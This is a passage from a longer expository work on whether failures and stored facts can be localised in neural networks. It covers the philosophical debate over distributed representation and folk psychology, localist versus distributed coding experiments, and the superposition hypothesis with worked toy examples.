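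Knowing what the hidden units mean would show which one is at fault. If an engineer had designed the first unit to hold a parcel's weight in kilograms, and the parcel weighed 4 kilograms, the fault would lie in h₁ rather than h₂. But as Smolensky observes, training never specifies what values hidden units should have. The range of the units also matters. If they were logistic, their values could not exceed 1, so with the present weights the output could not exceed 0.6. No change of state would then correct the error, and the fault would have to lie in the parameters.

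Several changes to the parameters would correct the error. To compare them, suppose the network already correctly outputs 0.2 when the hidden activations are (1, 0) and 0.4 when they are (0, 1).

| Change | Output for (1, 0.5), should be 1 | Output for (1, 0), should be 0.2 | Output for (0, 1), should be 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Raise b to 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Raise w₁ to 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
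| Raise w₂ to 1.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Train on the failed case alone | 1 | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| Set w₁ = 1.4, w₂ = 1.6, b = −1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Only the last change is a clean repair. The three cases require that

w₁ + b = 0.2

w₂ + b = 0.4

w₁ + 0.5w₂ + b = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives 0.5w₂ = 0.8, so w₂ = 1.6. The second equation then gives b = −1.2, and the first gives w₁ = 1.4. This is the only solution, and every parameter in it differs from its original value, so changing just one weight or bias cannot give a clean repair.

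An engineer can correct the failure by making the three changes together, adding 1.2 to each weight and subtracting 1.2 from the bias. The changes cancel in the two cases that were already right and add the missing 0.6 in the failed case. The failure can therefore be described precisely as a combination of changes, even though it does not lie in any single parameter. Much of the later disagreement is about whether finding such a combination counts as localising the failure.

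A repair is clean only for the cases that someone checked. When both hidden units are 0, this network gave 0 before the repair and now gives −1.2. If that output also had to stay at 0, the bias would have to be 0, and no pair of weights would satisfy all four conditions.

Larger networks usually allow many repairs, because they have more parameters than there are answers to protect. Suppose the network has a third hidden unit that is on in the failed case and off in the others, with an outgoing weight of 0. Raising that weight to 0.6 corrects the error without changing the other answers, including the one for (0, 0). The change to the other three parameters still gives the right answers in the three original cases, as does half of each repair or any other mixture that adds up to the missing 0.6. An engineer can now repair the network cleanly by changing a single weight, but because many other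 repairs are available, the success of this one does not show that the fault was in that weight.

### Two networks that know about dogs and fish

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary published with Smolensky's article, the philosopher Stephen Stich considers a network that answers yes to "Did the hippie touch the debutante?" and then learns to answer no. A conventional model of memory would store the first belief as a string of symbols and record the change of mind by adding a "not". In the network, training adjusts weights everywhere, and in general no identifiable group of elements represents the claim both before and after training.

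Ramsey and colleagues developed this into a full argument targeting folk psychology, philosophers' term for the everyday view of beliefs and desires. They argued that if certain networks are the right models of human memory, then beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them do not exist, just as there is no caloric, the fluid scientists once thought carried heat. They took no position on whether the networks are the right models.

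"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" argues that folk psychology treats beliefs as *functionally discrete*, meaning that one stored item can appear, disappear or help cause something while the others are unaffected. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. People assume there is a fact about whether he based this conclusion on the first belief, the second or both. They assume much the same about mistakes, so if the butler is innocent, it seems reasonable to ask which of Clouseau's beliefs misled him.

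Some models of memory have this property by design. In a semantic network, a kind of diagram that psychologists used in the 1970s, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can erase one node without changing the rest of the diagram. A search activates only some of the propositions, so the modeller can check which ones contributed to an answer. If the answer is wrong, the fault must lie in one of those propositions, a link, or the search procedure.

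For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, for a total of 73 weights and biases. Eight input units encoded an animal and eight encoded a feature, so "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained it by backpropagation on 16 propositions, ten true (such as "fish have gills") and six false (such as "fish have fleas"), until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

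Every answer Network A gives depends on many weights, many biases and several hidden units, each of which helps represent many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no distinct part of the network represents any one proposition, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur helped to cause a particular answer. Their conclusion is broader than Smolensky's in that it covers weights and biases as well as states.

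Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions plus a seventeenth, "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the added proposition would be easy to locate. The differences between Networks A and B were "many and widespread", and none of them corresponded to the extra proposition. They add that indefinitely many other networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and that these networks would have no common feature that a connectionist theory could describe. If so, finding where one network stores a fact would not help locate it in another.

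The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks that learn the same 16 propositions from different random starting weights will usually differ in weights throughout as well. A better test would be to train Network A on the new proposition and record which weights change. Even if every weight changed, that would not show that the new proposition lacks functional discreteness, because the clean repair in the worked example changes every parameter but affects only one of the three answers.

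The codes that Ramsey and colleagues chose for their propositions also matter, because they allow one rule to give all 16 answers. A proposition is true if it combines a fish with a feature that has few active units, or a dog or cat with a feature that has many. Of the eight feature units, four are active for fur, paws and legs, six for fleas, and only two for scales, fins and gills. Two of the animal units are active only for fish.

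A network with two hidden units that use step functions can apply this rule. The first unit has a weight of 1 from each feature unit, −5 from each of the two fish units, and a bias of −3.5. It turns on only for dogs and cats with fur, paws, fleas or legs. The second has a weight of −1 from each feature unit, 5 from each fish unit, and a bias of −6.5. Among the 16 propositions, it turns on only for fish with scales, fins or gills. The output unit outputs "true" if either hidden unit is on. This network would also classify "fish have eggs" correctly without further training, because the code for eggs has only three active units.

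Like Network A, the hand-built network has no part that stores "dogs have fur". This is because it applies one rule and has no separate facts to store, so the lack of a separate part for each fact need not mean that the facts are scattered. Its failures are also easy to trace. If it classified "dogs have fur" as false, an investigator would check whether the first hidden unit had come on and, if it had, would look at the connection to the output. A network can therefore lack functionally discrete facts and still fail in a definite place. Network A may work quite differently, since it had four hidden units and training set its weights. Its hidden activations for "dogs have fur", which Ramsey and colleagues write as (21, 75, 73, 12), do not look like the all-or-nothing activations of the hand-built network.

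### Activation patterns and dispositions

Several critics told Ramsey and colleagues that toy networks say nothing about human memory. Such a network might not scale up to thousands of propositions, and people can learn a new fact from a single sentence, without massive retraining. The reply was that the argument is conditional. If such networks are poor models of memory, then the "if" part is false and nothing follows about beliefs. They also denied that the networks could only repeat their training. Network A judged "cats have legs" true and "cats have scales" false, although neither had been in its training set. (The rule about active units gives both of those answers as well.)

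Other critics proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation across the four hidden units when the network receives that proposition. Each proposition produces a different pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these patterns are too brief to be beliefs. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they rarely think about it. People also hold many beliefs at once, while a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

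This reply works well for beliefs but much less well for failures. A wrong answer is an event, so an investigator can examine the state the network was in when it happened. In Network A, the output unit receives only the four hidden activations, so patching in all four from a run on "cats have gills" would make the network call "dogs have fur" false. This result is trivial because the four units are the whole hidden layer. Whether a smaller part of the pattern would do the same is a more useful question, and the answer doesn't depend on how briefly patterns last.

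Another proposal was that a long-standing belief is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. A network can have such a disposition while it is doing something else, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that these dispositions last, but object that they are not separate causes. When the network responds to one proposition, Ramsey and colleagues could identify no sense in which its dispositions to respond to two others either play a part or fail to play one. The same weights underlie all of these dispositions, so there is no way to say that Clouseau's belief about the train played a part and his belief about the hotel did not.

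### Can items share weights and still act separately?

The philosopher Frances Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that such networks have no separate part for each proposition, but she rejects the conclusion that the representation of a proposition cannot be a cause. That conclusion would follow only if every cause had to be a discrete part, which Ramsey and colleagues never argue for. Egan compares the representation to the gene responsible for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease, even though the complicated chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemists' theories.

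Egan is right that something can be spread out and still be a cause, but her example addresses only half of the problem. Genes mostly occupy their own stretches of DNA, so the sickle-cell gene resembles a fact stored across a hundred units that store no other fact. Ramsey and colleagues were concerned with facts stored in the same units and weights. For these, one also has to explain how one fact could be causally active while another is not.

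She also points out that functional discreteness cannot be quite as strict as the examples suggest. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can phone him. People lose beliefs in small clusters, so a fair test of a network should count a change as clean if it affects only the fact in question and whatever depends on it.

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that if the units and connections encoding one representation are causally active, then every other representation encoded by the same units and connections is active too. They offer a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted even though it has no separate location.

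The linear associator, the simple memory with weights of 11 and −2, shows how such a counterexample can work. Its first stored pair contributed 3 and 4 to the weights, and its second contributed 8 and −6. When the input is the first pattern, (0.6, 0.8), both weights are in use. The first pair contributes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 to the output, and the second contributes 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 6 = 0. Only the first pair affects the result, even though both pairs are stored in both weights.

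Ramsey was not persuaded by Forster and Saidel's network. His main criticism was that its features were either genuinely spread out or able to act separately, but never both. He was more willing to accept their point that networks storing the same fact might have something in common, and he revised what he had said about that. The associator gives his criticism some support. Its weights are 11 and −2, and nothing in them shows that 11 is the sum of 3 and 8. Storing the pattern (1, 0) with the output 11 and the pattern (0, 1) with −2 would have produced the same weights. So the division into two memories comes partly from the training history, or from the inputs an investigator chooses to try.

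It is also debatable whether the second memory is idle. It raises the output by 4.8 through one weight and lowers it by 4.8 through the other, so it is idle if the word means having no net effect, but not if it means doing nothing. Net effect seems the more useful standard for tracing a wrong answer, because a memory with no net effect cannot be why the answer is wrong.

The exact zero depends on the two input patterns being at right angles. If the second pattern had been (1, 0), still with an output of 10, it would have added 10 and 0 to the weights. The first pattern would then have produced 11 instead of 5, with 6 of the 11 coming from the wrong memory. An investigator who knew the stored pairs could still calculate each memory's share, but because both contributed, there would be no simple answer to which one caused the output.

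### Would the answer have been different without the belief?

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to identify the belief responsible for an action without locating it in the network. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* describes and criticises the proposal. On Clark's view, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but she would have dialled even if she had not believed that cats have fur. So her belief about the crash was a cause of the call and her belief about cats was not, however her brain is wired.

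Stich's objection uses Clouseau again. Suppose that the inspector actually reasoned from his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then not count the train belief as a cause, even though it was the only belief that led him to the conclusion. The test fails whenever a second belief would have led to the same conclusion without the first.

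This weakness affects any attempt to find causes by removing one thing at a time, in networks or elsewhere. The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B are a similar case. Investigators can partly avoid the problem by removing things in combination, as Qin and colleagues did.

Clark's test has a second difficulty in a network with shared weights, because it requires knowing what the network would have been like without the belief. Many different settings of the weights would make Network A stop judging that dogs have fur, and they would change its other answers in different ways. The test gives a definite result only if one fact can be removed while the others stay in place, which is what the dispute was about. Whether engineers can do this in practice is an empirical question.

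Clark later took a different view in *Dealing in Futures*, arguing that what makes it true that someone believes something is not a localised inner fact. To say that a person believes something is to describe what the whole person is able and inclined to do, and many separate mechanisms may underlie that. He points to patients with brain damage, who can lose one part of what everyday speech treats as a single ability, such as knowing a person or recognising an object. On this view, a network without a separate state for each belief gives no reason to doubt that beliefs exist, because people who talk about beliefs were never referring to separate inner states.

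In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's book on the subject, Stich (1994) reports that this view leads Clark to give up the idea that beliefs must be causes in any straightforward sense. Clark also adds two conditions for having a concept. A believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied the concept in the past, and must be capable of conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich replies that his cat surely cannot meet the first condition, although his family would insist that the cat has beliefs. His more serious complaint is that philosophers on every side, himself included, had been announcing what ordinary people think about beliefs without doing any research to find out.

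If Clark is right, folk psychology survives, but only because it includes no claim about where beliefs are. There need not be any particular internal state responsible for a false belief. His defence of beliefs therefore doesn't help an investigator trace a failure, and he and Smolensky nearly agree on this.

### The possibility of a hidden code

The most direct objection to Ramsey and colleagues' argument is that networks might store facts in a functionally discrete way that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that someone looking through the memory would have trouble locating it. Yet a person who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave every other one untouched. The weights of a trained network might have a similar order that casual inspection does not reveal.

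Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that comes close to showing that a hidden code is impossible, and that if someone discovered one, "our argument would be seriously undermined". They add only that critics should have to show that such a code is likely, because its mere possibility proves nothing.

That was a reasonable position in 1990, when nobody had found such a code. But it means that their conclusion did not follow from distributed encoding alone. It also required that no method of reading the weights or activations would ever separate one stored item from the rest, and they had looked for such a separation only in two networks with four hidden units each. Researchers have since looked in far larger networks, among single units and among patterns across many units. A code would count against Ramsey and colleagues only if it let an observer read what the network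 knows and its items also met their standard of discreteness. An engineer would have to be able to add or remove one item, or show that it contributed to a particular answer, while the others stayed the same.

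## The case that single units have meanings

The simplest code that an observer could read in a network would have one unit for each item. Psychologists who call themselves localists argue that both brains and trained networks often contain such units. The best-known localists are Mike Page, who published a "localist manifesto" in 2000, and Jeffrey Bowers.

### What localists claim

*Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (Page, 2017) restates the definition from Page's manifesto. A model is localist for a type of thing, such as words, if every familiar word has at least one unit that reaches its highest activation for that word, and the rest of the system uses that activation to identify the word.

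Under this definition, a localist model can use distributed patterns for other things, such as the sounds that make up a word. It can have several units for one word, so that losing one unit does not erase the word. A unit can also respond weakly to similar words. Page argues against people who think models should have no localist units at all.

Neuroscientists have a related idea, the *grandmother cell*. In *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (2017), Bowers describes it as the claim that the brain identifies a familiar word, object or face when a single neuron fires beyond some threshold. Localists don't defend the more extreme version that critics often attack, in which one irreplaceable neuron fires for a person's grandmother and never for anyone else.

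Some neurons respond very selectively. In 1969, Charles Gross and colleagues found a neuron in a monkey that responded to images of hands. He later recalled being nervous about calling it a "hand cell". In 2005, researchers recording from patients' brains found a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and another that responded both to pictures of Halle Berry and to her printed name. But Page notes that the Aniston neuron also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, and that the researchers declined to conclude that such neurons each stand for one thing.

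Bowers also argues that connectionism doesn't imply distributed encoding, because trained networks sometimes develop localist units without anyone designing them. In the 1990s, Istvan Berkeley and colleagues trained small networks on logic problems and recorded every hidden unit. They found some localist units when the activation function was bell-shaped, but none when it was the usual logistic function. So the type of encoding can depend on the activation function, a technical choice unrelated to the task.

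### The superposition catastrophe

Localists' main explanation for selective units is the *superposition catastrophe*, in which several patterns are active in the same units at once and can no longer be identified. Suppose a memory has six units, one for each letter in a given position: "b" or "c" at the start of a word, "a" or "o" in the middle, and "p" or "t" at the end. Each word activates three units, so the code is distributed with respect to words.

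Holding "bat" and "cop" in memory together activates all six units. So does holding "bap" and "cot", "bot" and "cap", or "bop" and "cat". The blend fits all four pairs equally well, the same problem as with the coloured shapes earlier. If each word had its own unit, only the units for "bat" and "cop" would be active.

A network can partly get around this by guessing that the words are ones it was trained on. If it was trained only on "bat", "cop", "cap" and "cat", then "bat" and "cop" is the only one of the four pairs that fits. Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut suggested in 2006 that their network model of short-term memory worked in roughly this way. But the guess becomes unreliable as the vocabulary grows. Once the network is also trained on "bot", the pair "bot" and "cap" fits just as well. The guess also fails for unfamiliar words, so a network trained on the original four words will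 return "bat" and "cop" when given "bap" and "cot".

### Networks that hold several words at once

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, tested whether this problem pushes networks towards localist codes. Martin's thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (2021), describes their method in detail. Their network had 200 hidden units and was recurrent, meaning that the hidden units also received their own previous activations, which carried information from one word to the next. After receiving a list of one, three, five or seven three-letter words, the network had to switch on the output unit for every word on the list, in any order.

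After training, they presented each word alone and recorded the activation of every hidden unit, much as a neuroscientist records from single cells. They measured a unit's selectivity for a word as the gap between its activation for that word and its closest activation for any other word, and called the unit localist if the gap was above 0.5.

When networks were trained on lists of seven words from a vocabulary of 30, with heavily overlapping input codes, an average of 21 of the 30 words had localist units. With a vocabulary of 300, there were more words than hidden units, and the networks developed units for letters instead. Networks trained on single words developed no letter units, those trained on lists of three developed an average of six, and those trained on lists of five or seven developed an average of 28.

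Letter units can't be a complete solution, though. The six units in the "bat" and "cop" example are letter units, and their blend is still ambiguous because it shows which letters occurred but not which ones belonged together. Accuracy on lists of seven from the larger vocabulary was only about 20%.

In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues asked whether such networks could also handle unfamiliar words. This time the network had to repeat the words in order. They trained it either on lists of up to nine words or on single words, then tested it on words it had never seen.

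| Training | Recall of unfamiliar words | Hidden units selective for a letter (above 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lists, 30-word vocabulary | Almost none | 0 |
| Lists, 300-word vocabulary | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 33 |
| Single words, 30-word vocabulary | 81% | 0 |
| Single words, 300-word vocabulary | 100% | 0 |

The networks with distributed codes could handle unfamiliar words or lists of words, but not both, although distributed codes are usually thought to be what lets a network generalise. In the network that handled both, 14 letters had a unit above the stricter selectivity threshold of 0.5. Making learning harder was not enough to produce such units. When Bowers and colleagues cut the hidden layer from a hundred units to ten, learning single words took 10 million trials instead of about 100,000, and still no unit became selective.

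They then removed the selective units one at a time. Four of the 33 were *less* active for their letter than for any other, and looked more like part of a distributed code for all the other letters. Removing one of the remaining 29 made the network fail on an average of 25% of the words containing that unit's letter, and on almost no other words. This is good evidence that many of these units do something specific, although the results varied enormously from unit to unit.

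| Unit's letter | Selectivity | Failures on words with that letter after removing the unit |
|---|---|---|
| i (unit 155) | 0.99 | 0% |
| x | 0.86 | 0% |
| k | 0.73 | 33% |
| i (unit 152) | 0.42 | 100% |
| f | 0.36 | 81% |

For five of the six most selective units, removing the unit caused failures on at most 1% of the relevant words. The network does just as well without unit 155, even though that unit responds almost perfectly to the letter "i". Its selectivity would make it the natural place to start for an investigator trying to find out why the network had stopped recalling words with "i".

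Bowers and colleagues suggest that unit 152 may have compensated for the loss of unit 155. Unit 155 did not compensate for the loss of unit 152, since the network failed on every "i" word when unit 152 was removed and unit 155 remained. The letter "x" had only one selective unit, and Bowers and colleagues accept that the network probably also had a distributed code for it. Martin goes further and takes the partial losses as a sign that the selective units were parts of distributed patterns.

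Martin also tried to reproduce the 2014 experiment in newer software. Networks with the original settings did not learn the task. Networks with other settings learned it at least as well as the originals, but none had a unit above 0.5, and longer lists did not lead to more selective units. Long short-term memory networks, a more powerful recurrent design, got 98% of the seven-word lists from the larger vocabulary right, yet no unit separated the words containing any one letter from the rest, even by the smallest margin. Networks can therefore avoid the superposition catastrophe without localist units.

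It is still unclear why the original networks developed selective units. Those networks started with unusually large random weights, and Martin found a unit with a selectivity of 0.498 for one word in an untrained network with similar weights. The large weights may help explain the word units, but they don't explain the letter units in the larger vocabulary, because the untrained networks had almost none. Martin's experiments also didn't test unfamiliar words, so the 2015 result has not been challenged in the same way.

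The superposition catastrophe can't be the only cause of selective units, because some networks that handle one item at a time also develop them. In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) expected arbitrary pairings to favour localist codes, since similar inputs then need unrelated outputs. They trained networks on random pairs of patterns under 36 combinations of conditions and found no localist units, even with a threshold of 0.3. Localist units appeared only when several photographs of the same person had to produce the same output. Bowers's short summary, *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (2017), reports that 16 of the 500 hidden units then each responded selectively to one person. Vankov and Bowers acknowledge that they don't yet know which conditions matter.

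### Which things get a unit?

Plaut and James McClelland, two leading defenders of distributed models, think localism has a more basic problem. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), they ask which things are supposed to have units. A grandmother is an easy case, because her grandchild meets the same person many times. But people meet most objects only once. Bowers recognises the toast on his breakfast plate although he has never seen it before, so he can't have a unit for that slice.

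A localist could reply that there is one unit for toast in general, but there are many kinds of bread, ways of toasting it and things to spread on it. However many units the localist adds, they will miss some distinction that matters in some situation. If the localist instead gives every slice its own unit, recognising a new slice will depend on the combined response of many old units, and Plaut and McClelland say that this is no longer a localist code. Distributed patterns avoid this problem because the patterns for two slices can overlap in some respects and differ in others.

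The objection matters for tracing failures. Suppose a network has a single unit for toast and wrongly classifies a burnt slice as edible. The toast unit is correctly on, so no unit is in the wrong state. Localist units help an investigator trace only mistakes about things that have their own units.

Page's definition partly avoids the objection by letting the modeller choose which things to consider. This makes "localist for words" a claim people can test on a particular network. But the definition doesn't predict which things a network or a brain will have units for, which is what Plaut and McClelland wanted to know.

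Plaut and McClelland had made a related complaint in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations* (2000), a reply to Page's manifesto. Early modellers wired their networks by hand and tended to give each unit a meaning, which was convenient for them but may not be useful to a brain. Plaut and McClelland preferred to let training find the code, arguing that a modeller who chooses it in advance learns little about why the brain uses it. They expected training to produce overlapping patterns in tasks where similar inputs need similar outputs, such as reading English aloud, and sparser, more separate patterns in tasks such as naming faces.

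Bowers accepts this standard and uses it to argue against Plaut and McClelland. His short-term-memory networks were of the type they favour, and learned localist codes without being designed to use them. If training discovers the codes that work, then localist codes must sometimes work best. This is a fair answer to the charge of stipulation, but the 2014 evidence for it is much weaker because Martin failed to reproduce the result.

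The two sides also disagreed about memory in the brain. Networks with overlapping patterns often lose old knowledge when they learn something new quickly, a problem known as *catastrophic interference*. McClelland and others had proposed that this is why the brain has two learning systems, a hippocampus that learns quickly with separate patterns and a cortex that learns slowly with overlapping ones. Page's localist networks avoid the interference altogether. Plaut and McClelland reply that if the cortex worked like that, it could learn quickly by itself, and there would be no explanation for why the brain divides learning between two systems.

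Plaut and McClelland's most useful point for tracing failures is that a selective response differs from localised knowledge. In a model of reading that McClelland and David Rumelhart built in 1981, each word has its own unit. The knowledge that "time" is a word lies only in the connections of the unit for "time", so removing that unit stops the model from recognising the word. Recording a unit's activity can't establish that knowledge is localised there. Unit 155 in the short-term-memory network responded to "i" almost perfectly, but the network's ability to recall that letter did not depend on the unit.

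### Can recordings distinguish the two codes?

Plaut and McClelland also doubt that recordings from brains support localism, because an experimenter can test a neuron on only a tiny fraction of the things it might respond to. One analysis of the human recordings estimated that each neuron in the region responds to 50 to 150 objects, which seems incompatible with having one unit per object.

Bowers answers with a localist model of reading that has about 30,000 units, each standing for one word. When he and his colleagues recorded these units in the same way, each responded to about 50 words. The unit for "dog" responds most strongly to "dog", but also to "log", "fog" and "jog". So a unit can respond to many things even when its designer gave it only one meaning.

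Page made the same argument about a much-cited 1996 study of monkeys, in which Larry Abbott and colleagues analysed recordings from 14 neurons that responded to faces. The number of faces they could distinguish using the neurons' activity rose exponentially with the number of neurons they included. They concluded that the code was "truly distributed", because they expected only a proportional rise in a localist code.

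To test this reasoning, Page built a network that was localist by design. It had 110 units, one for each of 110 photographs of faces, and each photograph was a list of 50 numbers. The input to a unit was

I = 2 − d + noise

where d is the distance between the photograph shown and the one the unit stood for. The units then competed, and the first to reach an activation of 1 gave the network's answer. With the noise at the level Page chose, the answer was always right.

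Page then analysed the activity of up to 14 units using Abbott and colleagues' method. He left out the unit for the face on display, since an experimenter would be very unlikely to find that exact neuron. The number of faces he could tell apart still rose exponentially with the number of units. Each extra unit added between about 0.24 and 0.42 bits of information, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 in the monkeys. By the original reasoning, 100 such units could represent at least 150 million faces, although the whole network represented only 110.

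Each unit responds to an input according to how similar it is to the thing the unit stands for. Page's example is a unit for his great-aunt, who looked like his grandmother. It would respond fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother and hardly at all to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks, so its activity helps tell those two apart although it stands for neither. Several such units together can identify a great many faces.

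Page is right that the monkey data do not rule out a localist code, but they don't favour one either. He admits that it would be hard to settle the matter with recordings from brains, because an experimenter would need to record from most of the relevant neurons while presenting most of the things they might stand for. The evidence he likes best is a 1994 study in which monkeys learned pairs of patterns. Some neurons responded most to the learned patterns and less as the experimenters altered them, as he would expect of localist units. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, try as many inputs as they like and remove any unit, so they have a much better chance of answering the question.

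### Networks built to be localist

Engineers don't have to wait for training to produce localist codes, since they can try to impose them. Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning*, proposes a way to do this in a language model, with a "locality dial" that runs from distributed to localist encoding. The design divides the positions in a text into blocks, each with its own rules, and adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

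total = task error + Σ αᵢ × (size of the attention weights for block i)

(The full version also has a term that limits the size of another set of attention weights.) High α values push the weights for irrelevant blocks to exactly zero, and low values let attention draw on many blocks. The model can also add a block when the existing ones leave its attention too spread out, if the improvement outweighs a fixed penalty.

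Diederich proves a limit on how much attention can go to the wrong blocks. If M positions lie outside the right block, and the best match inside it beats every match outside by a margin δ, then the share of attention that goes elsewhere is at most

M e^(−δ/τ) / (1 + M e^(−δ/τ))

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply attention favours the best match. With 1,000 outside positions and a margin of 10τ, no more than 4.3% of the attention can go astray. With a margin of 5τ the limit is 87%, which guarantees very little. The theorem assumes that the margin is large and doesn't show that training would make it so. In a standard transformer the same attention weights also serve every position, so someone building this design would have to give each block its own weights.

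Diederich's results are therefore conditional, and they do not establish whether such a model would perform as well as an ordinary one. Even if it did, its blocks would show which part of a text the model had used, but not which units held a particular fact. An investigator could discover that the model had attended to the wrong block, but would have no similar way to examine a mistake made after it had attended to the right one.

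A more direct approach is to restrict which weights each training example can change. In the earlier toy network of apes, each ape activated two shared units and one of its own, and learning that chimpanzees like onions changed all three weights. If the trainer lets that example change only the chimpanzee's own weight, that weight rises to 1 and the shared weights stay at 0. The output is then 1 for chimpanzees and 0 for gibbons, so the network gets both facts right and has nothing to relearn. Setting the chimpanzee's weight back to 0 would remove the fact about chimpanzees without changing anything else the network had learned.

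The network no longer generalises the fact, so it predicts nothing about gorillas. The fact also stays in its assigned place only if the restriction covers every example that teaches it. If the network saw a single unrestricted example about chimpanzees and onions before it had learned the fact, part of the fact would spread to the shared weights. The trainer of a large model would have to find all such examples in the training texts.

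## The case that meanings are directions across many units

Few units in an ordinary language model have a single clear meaning. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). In one vision model, a neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Interpretability researchers call such units *polysemantic*. Neuroscientists usually call this mixed selectivity, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022).

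Units like these are evidence against localist encoding, but the meanings may still be recoverable. A meaning might correspond to a fixed pattern across many units, and the network might add several such patterns together in the same units. People who hold this view call each pattern a *direction*. The activations of two units give a point on a plane, and a pattern such as 0.6 on one unit and 0.8 on the other gives an arrow from the origin. The further the point lies along the arrow, the more strongly the pattern is present. A layer with thousands of units works the same way in thousands of dimensions.

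### From clusters to directions

In the 1980s, researchers who could make little sense of single hidden units began to compare whole patterns of activation. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg did this with NETtalk, a network they had trained to pronounce English text. They averaged the hidden patterns for each pairing of a letter with a sound, then grouped the averages by similarity. Vowels and consonants fell into separate groups. This kind of cluster analysis shows which patterns are alike, but not what they are made of.

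Smolensky subtracted the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee, and treated the difference as meaningful. In the 2010s, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found meaningful differences of this kind in the lists of numbers that language systems use for words. For example, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

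Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a general hypothesis on findings of this kind. They call a property of the input that the network represents a *feature*, and they propose that each feature has its own direction. If m features are present with strengths x₁ to xₘ, and their directions are d₁ to dₘ, the activations are

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₘdₘ

One reason to expect meanings to be directions across many units is that every unit begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. A unit whose weights match a direction can detect the feature it represents in a single step, however many units the direction spans.

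The hypothesis also explains why some parts of a network are more likely than others to have meaningful units. An engineer could rotate all the directions in a transformer's running vector, adjust the weights that read it and write to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect the vector's individual entries to mean anything. In a feed-forward block, by contrast, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which favours features that line up with single units.

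Features often don't line up with individual units. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these extra directions causes interference, because each active feature looks like a slight activation of others. Interference does little harm when features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active together.

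Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that had to compress five features into two units and then recover them. When the features were often present, the trained network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

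### Five features in two units

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), and the other four follow at intervals of 72 degrees, at (0.309, 0.951), (−0.809, 0.588), (−0.809, −0.588) and (0.309, −0.951). To read a feature, we multiply each unit's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and add the two products, which gives the *dot product*. We then subtract 0.309 and replace any negative result with 0.

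If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the activations are (1, 0). The dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. After the subtraction, only feature 1 is left, at 0.691. The subtraction removes the interference with the two neighbouring features, but it also lowers the correct reading.

| Active features | Activations of the two units | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
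|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 0.951 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.588 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

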